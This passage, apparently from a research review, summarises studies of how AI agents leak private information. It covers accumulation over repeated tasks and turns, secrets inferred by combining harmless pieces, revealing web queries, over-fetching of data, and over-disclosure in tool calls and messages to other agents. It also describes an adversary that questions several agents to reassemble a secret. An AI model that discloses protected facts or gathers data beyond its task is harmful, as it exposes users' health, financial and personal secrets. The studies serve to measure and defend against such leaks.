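GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1%. These figures count every fact ever revealed, so they can't fall, and the size of the rise is more informative than the fact that they rose.

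If each fact had a 0.1% chance of leaking in every task, independently, 3.9% would have leaked after 40 tasks. The observed figure is about two and a half times as high. Dependence between tasks can't explain the gap, because 40 risks of 0.1% add up to at most 4% whether or not the tasks are independent. The average risk per task must have been at least 0.24%. A typical fact is off limits in only a little over half of the tasks, so its risk in each of those tasks was probably above 0.4%.

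The mismatch therefore shows that one task was a poor guide to the rest. The 0.1% may also rest on very little data. If it comes from one task for each of the ten users, it represents about one leaked fact out of some 840. Results for individual tasks also suggest that tasks differ a great deal. Over five tries, GPT-5 revealed almost nothing improper to a bank's loan officer, so a test built on the loan application would have made the model look nearly perfect. But it gave emergency room staff 25% of the health details it should have withheld from them.

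*CIMemories* gave GPT-5 each task as a separate prompt, with the same memories and no record of earlier messages, so the mismatch can't mean that the model became more careless as it went on. The model also had no tools. *CIMemories* therefore consists of many single-turn tests whose results the researchers added up for each user, which is closer to months of errands by an assistant than to a single run.

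The 25.1% measures a user's total exposure across messages to landlords, doctors, employers and others. No one recipient learned a quarter of the user's protected facts.

The five repeated passes point the other way from the 40 tasks. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each pass, about 40% would have leaked after five. Only 25.1% did, which suggests that some facts are much more prone to leak than others, as with the tasks in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Repetition still more than doubled the total, so one response per prompt missed most of the facts that GPT-5 would sometimes reveal.

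Training can greatly slow this growth. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same benchmark with five tries per task. Before training, the model had revealed about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks, but once trained to share information only where appropriate, it stayed below 5%.

### When leaks come early

The clearest evidence against steady accumulation comes from Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*. They used 485 scenarios from the AgentLeak benchmark in which two or more agents work together on legal, corporate, financial or healthcare tasks. They tracked one protected value in each scenario, such as an account number or a diagnosis. They ran every scenario twice with Qwen3-32B agents, changing the value between runs, for 970 conversations in total. They then counted how many conversations had leaked the value by turns 1, 3, 5, 10 and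 20.

The average number of protected values disclosed rose from 0.020 at turn 1 to 0.237 at turn 3, but then only to 0.349 by turn 20. Because the researchers tracked one value per conversation, these averages are also the shares of conversations that had leaked. The next table compares these shares with the formula's predictions from the rate at turn 1. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the approximate risk per turn among conversations that had not yet leaked.

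| By turn | Conversations with a leak | Predicted from turn 1 | Risk per turn since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 5.8% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 28.1% | 17.9% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 34.9% | 32.7% | 1.0% |

The formula's estimate is close at turn 20, but only by accident, since its estimates for earlier turns are wrong. Of the 339 conversations that leaked, 19 did so in the first turn and 211 (62%) in the next two. A one-turn test would therefore have missed 94% of them, while a three-turn test would have caught about two thirds.

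Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that disclosure comes mostly at the start, and they report no evidence of sustained accumulation. There is a clear jump by turn 3, but the last column suggests that leaks continued to accumulate more slowly afterwards, at just under 1% per turn, with no sign of stopping. If that rate held, about half of the conversations would have leaked by turn 50. The rate may be an underestimate because, as the researchers note, they did not cover all the scenarios at the same lengths.

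#### What the scripted turns contribute

Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted every turn after the opening task as one of several types, such as handing over a case, correcting an error or making small talk, so the agents didn't choose what kind of conversation to have. In one type, the confirmation question, an agent asks another to confirm, deny or restate a specific value. If the value is right, a straightforward answer discloses it.

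Agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of confirmation turns, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for every other type of turn. About 85% of first disclosures came in confirmation turns, so the jump by turn 3 probably reflects the timing of the script's first request for confirmation. If that request had come at turn 12, the jump would presumably have come then, and a three-turn test would have missed it.

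The low figure for turn 1 comes from a turn that contained only the opening task, which gave the agent little reason to repeat the secret. A single-turn test made up of confirmation questions might have found a leak rate near 26%, not far below the 34.9% that leaked over all 20 turns. The low figure seems to have depended more on what the agent was asked than on the number of turns.

How closely real runs resemble these conversations depends on how often somebody asks such a question. An assistant that works through a calendar and a mailbox on its own may never be asked one.

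#### Does tracking one value create a ceiling?

Each conversation adds at most one disclosure to the count, because counting stops once the tracked value has leaked. The scenarios contain other protected information, so a conversation that reveals an account number at turn 3 and a diagnosis at turn 15 may count only once. The averages therefore understate how much agents disclose in total over 20 turns.

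However, the ceiling doesn't explain why the rate fell after turn 3. At that point 740 of the 970 conversations had not leaked and still could, and the risk per turn fell sharply even among these. One likely reason is that the script's most effective question had already been asked in many of them. Another is that the conversations most prone to leak had already leaked, as in the audits by Das and colleagues.

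*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) also found that leaks come early. It turned CIMemories into conversations between two agents, each with its own user's memories. For almost every model, the leak rate per turn peaked in the first or second of six turns and then declined. Each user had dozens of protected facts, so the decline can't be due to having only one fact to leak.

Sharma and colleagues also compared one-turn with six-turn conversations for three small models, measuring the share of protected facts that leaked at any point. With no privacy instruction, the results varied widely:

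- Qwen3-4B rose from about 1.6% to 4.9%. Six independent turns at the first rate would have given about 9%.
- Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 0.6% to 0.8%.
- Qwen3-8B stayed at about 2.4%.

(One of the paper's tables gives figures ten times as high as its text does.) Telling Qwen3-4B to consider whether each disclosure suited its recipient reduced the growth from about three times to one and a half. A single-turn test would have given nearly the right total for one of these three models and missed two thirds of it for another.

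Larger models differ in when they leak, too. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of conversations between agents with private information, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus often leaked a substantial part of that information by the second or third round. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick tended to leak later. A test that stopped after three rounds would make those two look safer than they are over a longer conversation.

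## Can an agent reveal a secret by combining harmless pieces?

Most of the leaks counted so far were facts stated in material the agent already had, such as a diagnosis in a patient's file. But nothing Ines's assistant read mentions her treatment. Someone could infer it only by combining the receipt, the directory entry and the calendar.

Learning a secret from several pieces, none of which reveals it alone, is called combined inference. Qiao and colleagues define it for agents by three conditions:

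- The conclusion is sensitive.
- No single tool return (the output of one tool call) supports the conclusion.
- Some set of two or more returns does support it.

Pieces "support" a secret here if a judge would infer it from them with high confidence, even if it doesn't follow logically. The number of pieces needed therefore depends on the secret's wording. The receipt and the directory are enough to suggest that Ines once visited a clinic, but the calendar is also needed to suggest regular treatment.

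Either the agent or the observer can combine the pieces. Ines's assistant might work out the truth and write "clinic" to Paul, or it might write only the address and leave Paul to work it out. Lahjouji and Colaco reserve "composition" for disclosures that emerge only from two or more responses, which would exclude cases where the assistant states the conclusion in one message.

If the agent combines the pieces, the secret appears in a single message, and a test that checks that message can catch it. If the observer combines them, every message may look harmless, so a test has to check everything the observer has received together.

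### Mosaics and linked records

The idea that harmless pieces can together reveal a secret, known as the mosaic theory, is much older than AI agents. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, Pozen (2005) traces how US federal agencies have used it to argue for keeping harmless-looking documents secret, because an adversary could piece them together. They argued this more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but finds that agencies have applied it in "unfalsifiable" ways. Almost any document could be part of some mosaic, so an agency that doesn't have to say which one can withhold almost anything.

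Warnings about agents could have the same weakness. A claim that an agent can infer a secret by combining pieces is testable only if it names the secret and the pieces and shows that no piece reveals the secret alone, which is what the three conditions require.

*k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes a set of Massachusetts medical records that had no names but included birth dates, sexes and ZIP codes. The Cambridge voter list had the same three details, with names. Six people on the list shared the birth date of William Weld, then the state's governor. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. Anyone with both lists could match these details and find the governor's diagnoses.

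An agent can do this kind of linking for anyone who asks. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of someone who posts a conference's acceptance email with the identifying details masked and calls it their first paper. In another post, the same person praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An agent that reads both posts and the list can infer the person's university and that they are the first author of a listed paper, which may leave very few candidates.

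### When the agent does the combining

In that example, somebody sets out to identify a stranger, but Qiao and colleagues study agents that reveal a secret while doing an ordinary job. In their illustration, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge on a bank statement and a matching lunch in the calendar. The contacts list shows that the guest recruits for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

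Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, contains 1,000 synthetic cases. To build each case, the researchers started with a sensitive conclusion based on privacy laws and policies and split it into two to five fragments. They put each fragment in a separate tool return, next to information the task would need, and added irrelevant returns to bring the total to six. They wrote the user's request last. It required every return that contained a fragment, but it didn't require the conclusion.

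Models then checked that no single return supported the conclusion, that the fragments together supported it, and that an agent could complete the task without stating the conclusion. People reviewed 30% of the cases and agreed with the models' verdict on these three conditions 94% of the time.

With reasoning switched off, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the secret in 88.6%. Leak rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

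An agent could not do these tasks properly without also collecting every piece of the secret. The 88.6% therefore measures how often models state the secret when they probably hold all its pieces. As Qiao and colleagues point out, it doesn't estimate how often agents end up with such pieces in real use.

#### What counts as a leak

In one case, an agent doing a background review has to check whether an anonymised record matches an identity record. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same two tools and received the same results. Both completed the task by reporting that the records matched, but Qwen3-32B added that a marker in the record referred to custody and a court outcome, which revealed that the person had a criminal justice record.

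Other cases are less convincing. In one, the secret is that a person has "packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", which few people would consider a secret. One of the two essential returns also includes a legend that explains the relevant marker in almost the same words. Qwen3-32B's answer counted as a leak, but the phrase could have come from that legend.

The judge for leaks is given only the secret and the answer, so its verdicts don't show whether a model inferred the secret or copied a telling phrase. That matters little to the person whose secret is revealed, but it makes the 88.6% leak rate weaker evidence about models' tendency to draw inferences. Copying is unlikely to explain most of the leaks, because the average leak rate was still 82.3% in the third of cases with the fewest verbal cues to the secret.

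#### More pieces, more leaks

One might expect a secret in five pieces to be safer than a secret in two, because the model has more to put together. The opposite happened:

| Essential returns | Tasks completed | Secret revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

Most of the increase occurs between two and three returns. Each row contains different cases, so the table doesn't show that adding a piece to a given case makes a leak more likely. The increase may occur because every essential return also contains something the task needs, so an answer that draws on five returns has to discuss more of the material around the secret than one that draws on two.

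#### Together or one at a time

The leak rate hardly changed when models received the tool returns one after another instead of all at once. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B repeated all 1,000 cases, choosing one tool at a time and reading its return before choosing another or stopping. They revealed the secret in 85.5% of cases, compared with 85.9% in a fresh run that gave them all the returns at once. They completed about as many tasks either way.

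Leakage depended on the evidence the model had gathered by the time it wrote, not on the number of turns. A single-turn test can therefore measure this kind of leak well if its prompt contains all the pieces.

The check covers short runs, with at most six returns from storage. It doesn't test what happens when the pieces are hundreds of steps apart, or when the agent's software has condensed the context between them.

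#### Reasoning, instructions and training

Four of the models repeated the test with reasoning switched on, with and without an instruction to protect privacy. The figures are average leak rates in the final answer:

| Instruction | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.4% |
| Report only what the task needs | 87.1% | 69.8% |
| Keep to the recipient, purpose and context | 88.0% | 71.4% |
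| Follow privacy law and policy | 86.7% | 73.3% |

The instructions cut leakage by 8 to 12 percentage points with reasoning but barely helped without it. This fits the earlier finding by Goel and Gurevych that leakage fell sharply when a model had to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. A model that must answer immediately can't do that. Even with the best combination, about seven in ten answers still contained the secret.

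The reasoning trace can also leak the secret. With no privacy instruction, 82.4% of the visible traces stated it, and in 11% of outputs it appeared in the trace but not in the answer. Those cases do harm only if an unauthorised person can read the trace, for example through the logs. Checking the trace would also miss many leaks, because 402 of the 705 outputs whose trace didn't state the secret had it in the answer.

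Training reduced leakage more than instructions did. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,500 answers that completed the task safely, then on 1,800 pairs of good and bad answers. The bad answers stated the secret, gave needless private detail or refused a task that the model could have done safely. On 500 new cases, with reasoning off, leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, while task completion fell from 98.8% to 97.4%. The best instruction reduced leakage only to 74.0% on the same cases. The trained model still leaked in nearly two thirds of the new cases, even though the researchers built them by the same method as the training cases.

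### When a search provider does the combining

In TOP-Bench, the final answer reveals the secret. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) study what an agent's web searches reveal to someone who never sees the answer. Their agent does research for a company, using the company's private documents and the web. An observer, such as a search provider or a browser extension, sees every web query in order, but not the documents or the agent's searches within them.

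The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which answering one requires the previous answer. The first question in one chain is how much traffic grew in 2020 at a company called Lee's Market. A private document gives the answer, 15%. The next question includes that figure and is about a public document, for example in what year Instagram's share of some content was 15%.

Suppose the agent searches the web twice for Lee's Market's traffic growth before finding the answer, 15%, in the company's files. It then uses that figure in a web search about something else. The first two queries show what the agent wanted to know but not the answer, and the third contains a number with no obvious link to Lee's Market. An observer who sees all three can guess that the agent found its answer and reused it, and so conclude that Lee's Market's traffic grew by 15% in 2020.

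Gurung and colleagues had a language model play the observer and measured three kinds of leak:

- *Intent leakage* means that the observer can tell what questions the agent is researching.
- *Answer leakage* means that the observer can answer a question about the private documents when given the question.
- *Full-information leakage* means that the observer can make a true claim about the documents without any question to guide it.

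Answer leakage slightly overstates the danger, because the observer learns from the question what to look for. A real search provider wouldn't know to ask about traffic growth in 2020. The main measure, privacy leakage, excludes intent. It is the share of tasks in which the observer gets any answer or claim at least partly right.

Across six models, privacy leakage ranged from 9.7% for Gemma 4 31B to 42.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. A privacy instruction reduced Gemma's rate to 1.9% but left StepFun 3.5 Flash's unchanged at just under 40%. Where the instruction helped, this seems to be mainly because the agents searched the web less, not because they worded their queries more carefully.

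#### Training an agent to search discreetly

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways. The first rewarded it only for good research, such as finding the right document. The second, called Privacy-Aware Deep Research (PA-DR), also penalised it for queries that revealed private information.

To set the penalty, they trained a second model to estimate the probability that a list of queries leaks something private. Each time the agent plans a search, it issues a batch of one or more queries, and the method calculates two costs:

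- direct cost = max(0, *P*(new batch) − 0.5)
- mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(recent queries with the new batch) − max(*P*(recent queries without it), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose the leak probability is 0.2 for the new batch alone, 0.4 for the recent queries alone, and 0.9 for both together. The direct cost is zero because the batch is harmless alone. The mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4. It applies to the batch that completed the leak, so the agent can learn which searches to change.

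The next table gives results for tasks about a company that did not appear in the training data.

| | Before training | Trained for research only | Trained with PA-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain answered correctly | 48.7% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| Privacy leakage | 34.0% | 51.8% | 6.5% |
| Intent leakage | 51.1% | 63.5% | 24.2% |
| Answer leakage | 18.7% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Full-information leakage | 11.7% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
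| Web queries per task | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

Training the agent only for research made it better at its job but also made it leak much more, partly because it sent almost twice as many web queries, which gave an observer more information. The PA-DR agent also searched more often than the untrained one, but it leaked about a fifth as much because it had learned to leave out details that tie a query to the company. After training, 16.8% of its queries named the company, down from 42.9%, and 5.3% contained a percentage, down from 17.3%.

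In one task about a password policy, for example, the untrained agent named the company in a query, while the PA-DR agent searched for the effect of such policies in healthcare generally. But the PA-DR agent's first query still named the company, and the observer recovered part of a private fact.

The results for two other small models were similar, with one exception. Before training, Gemma 3 4B leaked in 0.7% of tasks, because it hardly ever searched the web, and answered 7.4% of the chains. PA-DR raised its leakage rate to 3.7% and the share of chains it answered to 18.9%.

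#### How much of this is a mosaic?

The headline rate counts any leak from the full list of queries, including leaks that a single query would have caused, so it doesn't show how many leaks needed several queries. Training with the direct cost alone reduced privacy leakage to 15.1%, and also accounting for combinations across batches reduced it further to 6.5%. But one batch can contain several queries, so the direct cost already covers some combinations.

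Simple redaction also reduced leakage. A filter removed from each query any names and figures the agent had already seen in private documents. This cut the untrained model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6%, with no loss of accuracy. Adding the filter to the PA-DR agent reduced its leakage to 2.0%. Many of the leaks evidently depended on a recognisable name or number in the query.

The rates also depend on how capable the observer is. The observer in the main results was StepFun 3.5 Flash, which had also provided the labels for training the penalty. When the researchers replaced it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 100 tasks, every rate was higher for the same queries, though the order of the three agents didn't change. Privacy leakage was 52.0% before training, 75.7% after training for research only and 14.3% after PA-DR. Opus could also tell what the PA-DR agent was researching in 75.7% of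 tasks, which would be a problem for a company trying to hide a planned acquisition, even if the agent concealed the figures.

Gurung and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke leaks. They kept a web question only if a model's trial searches for it included the private answer from the previous step. They also gave the observer every query from one task, with no other traffic mixed in. The absolute rates are therefore stress-test results and don't predict how often agents would leak in ordinary use.

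### When someone questions several agents

Unlike a search provider, which can use only the queries it receives, a colleague or another agent can choose what to ask and whom to ask next. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested an adversary that questions several agents, each with a different table of data.

In their example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. From their answers, the adversary learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. It infers that John is worried about his heart. Each agent has answered a routine question, and none sees the others' answers.

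The researchers wrote 119 scenarios covering secrets and harmless conclusions, both of which required answers from several agents. The harmless conclusions matter because agents could protect every secret by refusing to answer anything. The adversary, played by Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for reaching each conclusion, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what an unaided attacker would achieve.

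Patil and colleagues compared two main defences with a baseline in which each agent reasons step by step about its own data. In the *theory-of-mind* defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and what the questioner could infer from another answer. In the *consensus* defence, the agents share their records of questions and answers and vote on each new request, and a single vote against blocks it.

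| Agents' model | Defence | Secrets protected | Harmless conclusions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baseline | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% |

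Both defences protected far more secrets than the baseline. Theory of mind made the agents more suspicious of everyone, which lowered Gemini's score on harmless requests by 13 percentage points. Consensus avoided that drop, perhaps because agents that can see the whole series of questions can better tell harmful questions from harmless ones.

Patil and colleagues conclude that consensus offers the best balance, but this is clear only for Gemini. With Qwen, a single agent that voted several times on its own answer did about as well as consensus on average, protecting more secrets but blocking more harmless requests. With GPT-5, giving each agent a list of sensitive combinations and the history of questions protected 92.1% of secrets and allowed 64.0% of harmless conclusions, a slightly better average than either of the main defences. The same list and history did not help Qwen, which protected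 29.8% of secrets.

A serious limitation is that agents using either defence had a list of which combinations of facts were sensitive. Ines's assistant has no such list, and anyone writing one would be unlikely to think of combining a parking receipt with a directory entry. Some of the protection may also have come from the adversary's own mistakes. Even under the baseline, it failed to reach about a third of the harmless conclusions, so it probably got some of the secrets wrong too.

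### A search that found no reconstruction

Secrets may emerge from harmless pieces less often than the studies above might suggest. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this in the multi-agent scenarios they had used to track direct disclosure, and found no confirmed case.

They considered only material that did not disclose the protected value, and asked whether someone could reconstruct the value from it. They tried this in three ways, using a language model as the judge:

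| Evidence available | Instances or pairs | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels together | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| Two agents' views together | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

That makes 179,098 instances and pairs. The researchers manually audited all 550 that the judge had flagged and rejected every one. In the single-channel test, the judge had mostly picked out a decoy value or confused one type of field with another. With two channels, both typically contained the same wrong value. Of the 503 pairs of agents, 443 contained no evidence of the true value. In the other 60, one agent's view already contained the value word for word, so it had not been pieced together.

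The audit shows the risk of relying on a model to detect combined inference. Without the audit, Ogundoyin and Ikram would have reported hundreds of reconstructions that never happened. But the audit covered only the flagged cases, so it could remove false reconstructions from the count but not add real ones that the judge missed.

The total also overstates the strength of the evidence, because all the pairs come from the same 485 scenarios. If each scenario counts once, finding no reconstructions rules out only rates above about 0.6% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. That limit is still far below 88.6%.

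### Why the results clash

TOP-Bench counts it as a leak when an agent works out a secret and states it. Ogundoyin and Ikram would count the same statement as direct disclosure and exclude it from their search for reconstructions. Their null result therefore provides little evidence about agents that combine pieces themselves. It is more relevant to MosaicLeaks and to Patil and colleagues' scenarios, where the observer combines the pieces.

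Patil and colleagues split each secret among several agents so that an adversary could reassemble it, whereas Ogundoyin and Ikram took their scenarios from AgentLeak, which was not designed to hide secrets in pieces. Many of AgentLeak's protected values are details such as account numbers, which nobody could deduce from harmless facts about a person. It also includes some diagnoses, which are easier to infer, for example from a prescription, but nothing guaranteed that the scenarios would contain the necessary clues.

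The null result also doesn't cover some ways of combining information. The tests joined at most two channels or two agents' views, so they could miss a secret spread over three. They also gave observers no information from outside the scenario. Without it, Sweeney's method would have failed because it needed the voter list, and Paul's would have failed because he has to look up the address.

None of this makes combined inference impossible. Two pieces of data can each say nothing about a secret and still determine it completely when someone puts them together. The open question is how often this happens in ordinary work. For secrets that the agent itself puts together, the share of runs with a leak is the product of two numbers:

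share of runs that leak = share of runs in which the agent gathers a revealing set × share of those in which it states the conclusion

TOP-Bench is designed so that nearly every run contains a set of harmless pieces that together reveal a secret. It therefore estimates how often agents state the secret when they have such a set, which is about 90% of the time. If agents did so at the same rate in real use and 1% of real runs contained a revealing set, 0.9% of runs would leak a secret this way. If 20% of runs contained one, about 18% would leak.

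The second number is also uncertain. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also created secrets that can't be inferred from any single session, but agents disclosed only 5.9% to 13.9% of them through memory. TOP-Bench's rate may be higher because its tasks require the agent to discuss every tool result that contains a fragment of the secret.

The first number is unknown because nobody has sampled real runs and checked how many contain a sensitive conclusion that meets the three conditions.

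## Where does information leak before the final answer?

What an agent fetches determines whether it holds the pieces of a secret. The information can then pass into tool calls, messages to other agents, shared memory and clicks on a website before the agent writes its final answer. Researchers have measured leakage at each of these points, but mostly in separate studies with different scenarios and definitions of a leak, so their rates don't show which point leaks the most.

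### Fetching more than the task needs

Suppose an assistant needs a patient's latest glucose and HbA1c readings (two measures of blood sugar). It can request only those two fields or the whole record, which also contains the patient's national ID number and home address. Either request completes the task. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built 1,182 cases around choices like this and recorded what ten agents fetched.

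The cases cover seven ways an agent can fetch more data than it needs. It might open an unrelated staff roster, load a patient's full history when the task concerns only today, or read a file whose name marks it as off-limits. Nobody attacks the agent, and every task can be completed without the extra data.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Fetched data outside the task's scope | The same, among completed tasks |
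|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 53.9% |

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to fetch more data than they needed, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents. Llama 3.2 3B rarely over-fetched even on the tasks it completed, so failing before fetching anything doesn't fully explain its low rate, although those tasks may have been the easier ones. Agents don't need excess data to perform well, since GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-fetched less than half as often.

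The standard is strict because an item is within scope only if the agent can't complete the task correctly without it. Anything that only helps confirm an answer is out of scope. In one case, the user asks for a scholarship report, and a spreadsheet with the same name also contains details of a student's psychiatric treatment. An agent that opens the spreadsheet to check the figures counts as over-fetching, though it may not know what the file contains until it opens it.

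Instructions only partly reduce over-fetching. When Zhang and colleagues added a system prompt about the kinds of data to avoid, over-fetching fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five agents tested with the prompt still over-fetched at more than half their original rate.

### Is fetching already a leak?

Zhang and colleagues call over-fetching a privacy leak, because data minimisation applies to collecting data as well as sharing it. Under El Yagoubi and colleagues' definitions, an agent that reads an address and does nothing with it has only been exposed to it.

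Whether fetching the address leaks it depends on who receives it. If the agent runs on the hospital's own computers, fetching the address reveals it to nobody new. If the agent sends its prompts to an outside company that runs the model, that company receives the address as soon as the agent's next prompt includes it, regardless of what the agent later writes to anyone else.

Over-fetching makes later leaks possible even without a new observer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by switching off each agent's tools after the task and asking a question aimed at the protected information. Claude Sonnet 4 had over-fetched in 52.0% of cases, and it disclosed the information in nearly 90% of those. GPT-5.1 did so in about 80% of the cases where it had over-fetched. The test shows that the data remain available to anyone who can question the agent, but it does not measure how often anyone would ask.

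The follow-up questions also revealed a weakness in the measurement. In 13% of cases on average, the agent disclosed protected information even though the researchers had detected no over-fetching. The check on fetched data may have missed some items, or the judge may have counted lucky guesses as disclosures.

Agents disclosed protected information most often, in 53.3% of cases on average, when it wasn't stated but could be inferred from other facts. In one case, itemised purchases that the task didn't require pointed to a pregnancy. An agent that retrieves a wide range of data is therefore more likely to hold facts that together reveal a secret, as Ines's assistant did. It could probably have rearranged her week from the calendar alone. If it hadn't opened the parking receipt, it would have had no address to put in the message to Paul.

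### When the search returns too much

An agent can't always fetch only what it needs, because a search of a company mailbox returns whatever matches. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) tests what agents pass on after such a search. In one of its 125 scenarios, Alice, a data scientist, asks an assistant to email her department head to request a larger budget for computer chips. The search finds usage statistics that support the request and evidence that Alice's team played video games while the system was down.

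Scenarios normally contained four items the message needed and four it should have left out. A language model simulated the email, chat and calendar tools. The researchers scored only the agent's final message.

Grok-3 included at least one sensitive item in 50.9% of its messages and GPT-5 in 27.8%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 15.8%, but conveyed only 53% of the necessary items, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Two privacy prompts lowered GPT-5's rate only to 21–22% and made it omit more of what the recipient needed.

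The amount of retrieved material also affected leakage. When Fu and colleagues increased the number of items from one of each kind to twelve, GPT-5 disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive items, but more of its messages contained at least one. So risk can accumulate even within a single message. When the user listed places to look without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of messages with a leak nearly doubled.

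A single-turn test whose prompt contains only one secret and one harmless fact will probably understate how often an agent leaks after a real search.

### What goes into a tool call

A tool usually needs some private information, so the question is which facts each tool should get. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, wrote down the answer for every fact and every tool in 2,150 cases. This is part of their example for a clinic:

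| Fact | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Notification | Team handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone number | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symptom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance type | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Workflow status | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A tool call over-discloses a fact when its arguments include the fact, word for word or in a paraphrase, and the table doesn't allow that tool to have it. For example, an agent may put a symptom in a prescription, but copying it into a payment note is a violation.

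The researchers ran nine agents with working tools connected to simulated business systems, and logged what each system received. On the 1,150 cases written for the benchmark, the agents scored 92 to 98 out of 100 for completing the work. They scored 19 to 28 on an index of over-disclosure, where lower is better. The index combines several measures and isn't a percentage of runs.

Agents put a forbidden fact into a support ticket in about 51% of the opportunities they had, and into a handoff to another team in about 35%. Many of these disclosures were in free-text fields, such as notes and summaries, which don't limit what an agent can enter the way a card number field does.

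The agents never saw the table of permissions, so they had to infer what each tool needed. Some of the rules are also debatable. The table allows a medication pickup number in the clinic's handoff but not the patient's name, which a colleague taking over the case might reasonably want. A hospital that allowed the name would count fewer violations in the same runs.

### A clean message at the end of a run

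Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSCOPE*, followed information through the whole run. They represent a run as a Privacy Flow Graph, in which every transfer of information is an arrow labelled with the five parameters of contextual integrity. In one scenario, Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager, Michael, that she is sick. If the assistant writes a discreet message, the run might look like this:

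| Flow | What it carries | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Emma to assistant | A request to tell Michael she is sick | Yes |
| Assistant to apps | Searches of her contacts, calendar and email | Yes, if they are narrow enough |
| Apps to assistant | Michael's contact details, but also fertility appointments and emails about IVF | No |
| Assistant to Michael | A note that Emma is sick today | Yes |

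Michael learns nothing he shouldn't, so a test of the final message would record a success. But the assistant now has information about Emma's fertility treatment in its context, and could reveal it if Michael asks a follow-up question.

The benchmark has 62 scenarios, all about Emma, with labels for what is appropriate at each stage. Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the final output leaked information in 24% to 40% of scenarios, while 82% to 94% had a violation somewhere in the run.

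Much of that gap comes from flows the agent doesn't fully control. Most violations occurred in Emma's instructions, when she told the assistant more than it needed to know, or in what the apps returned. The researchers wrote the instructions and put sensitive material in the apps where a careless agent would come across it. The high totals are good evidence that earlier steps can contain violations even when the final message doesn't, but they don't show that agents send private information to the wrong people in more than 80% of tasks.

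The totals also depend heavily on how violations are counted. For GPT-5, a keyword search found violations in 53% of scenarios, while a language-model judge found them in 82%. Ngong and colleagues attribute the difference to violations that the keyword search misses. That is plausible, but they report no human check of the judge's extra findings, and a judge can also flag violations that didn't occur.

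### Messages between agents

When several agents share a job, one often passes its whole file to another. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which only had to verify something, and then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

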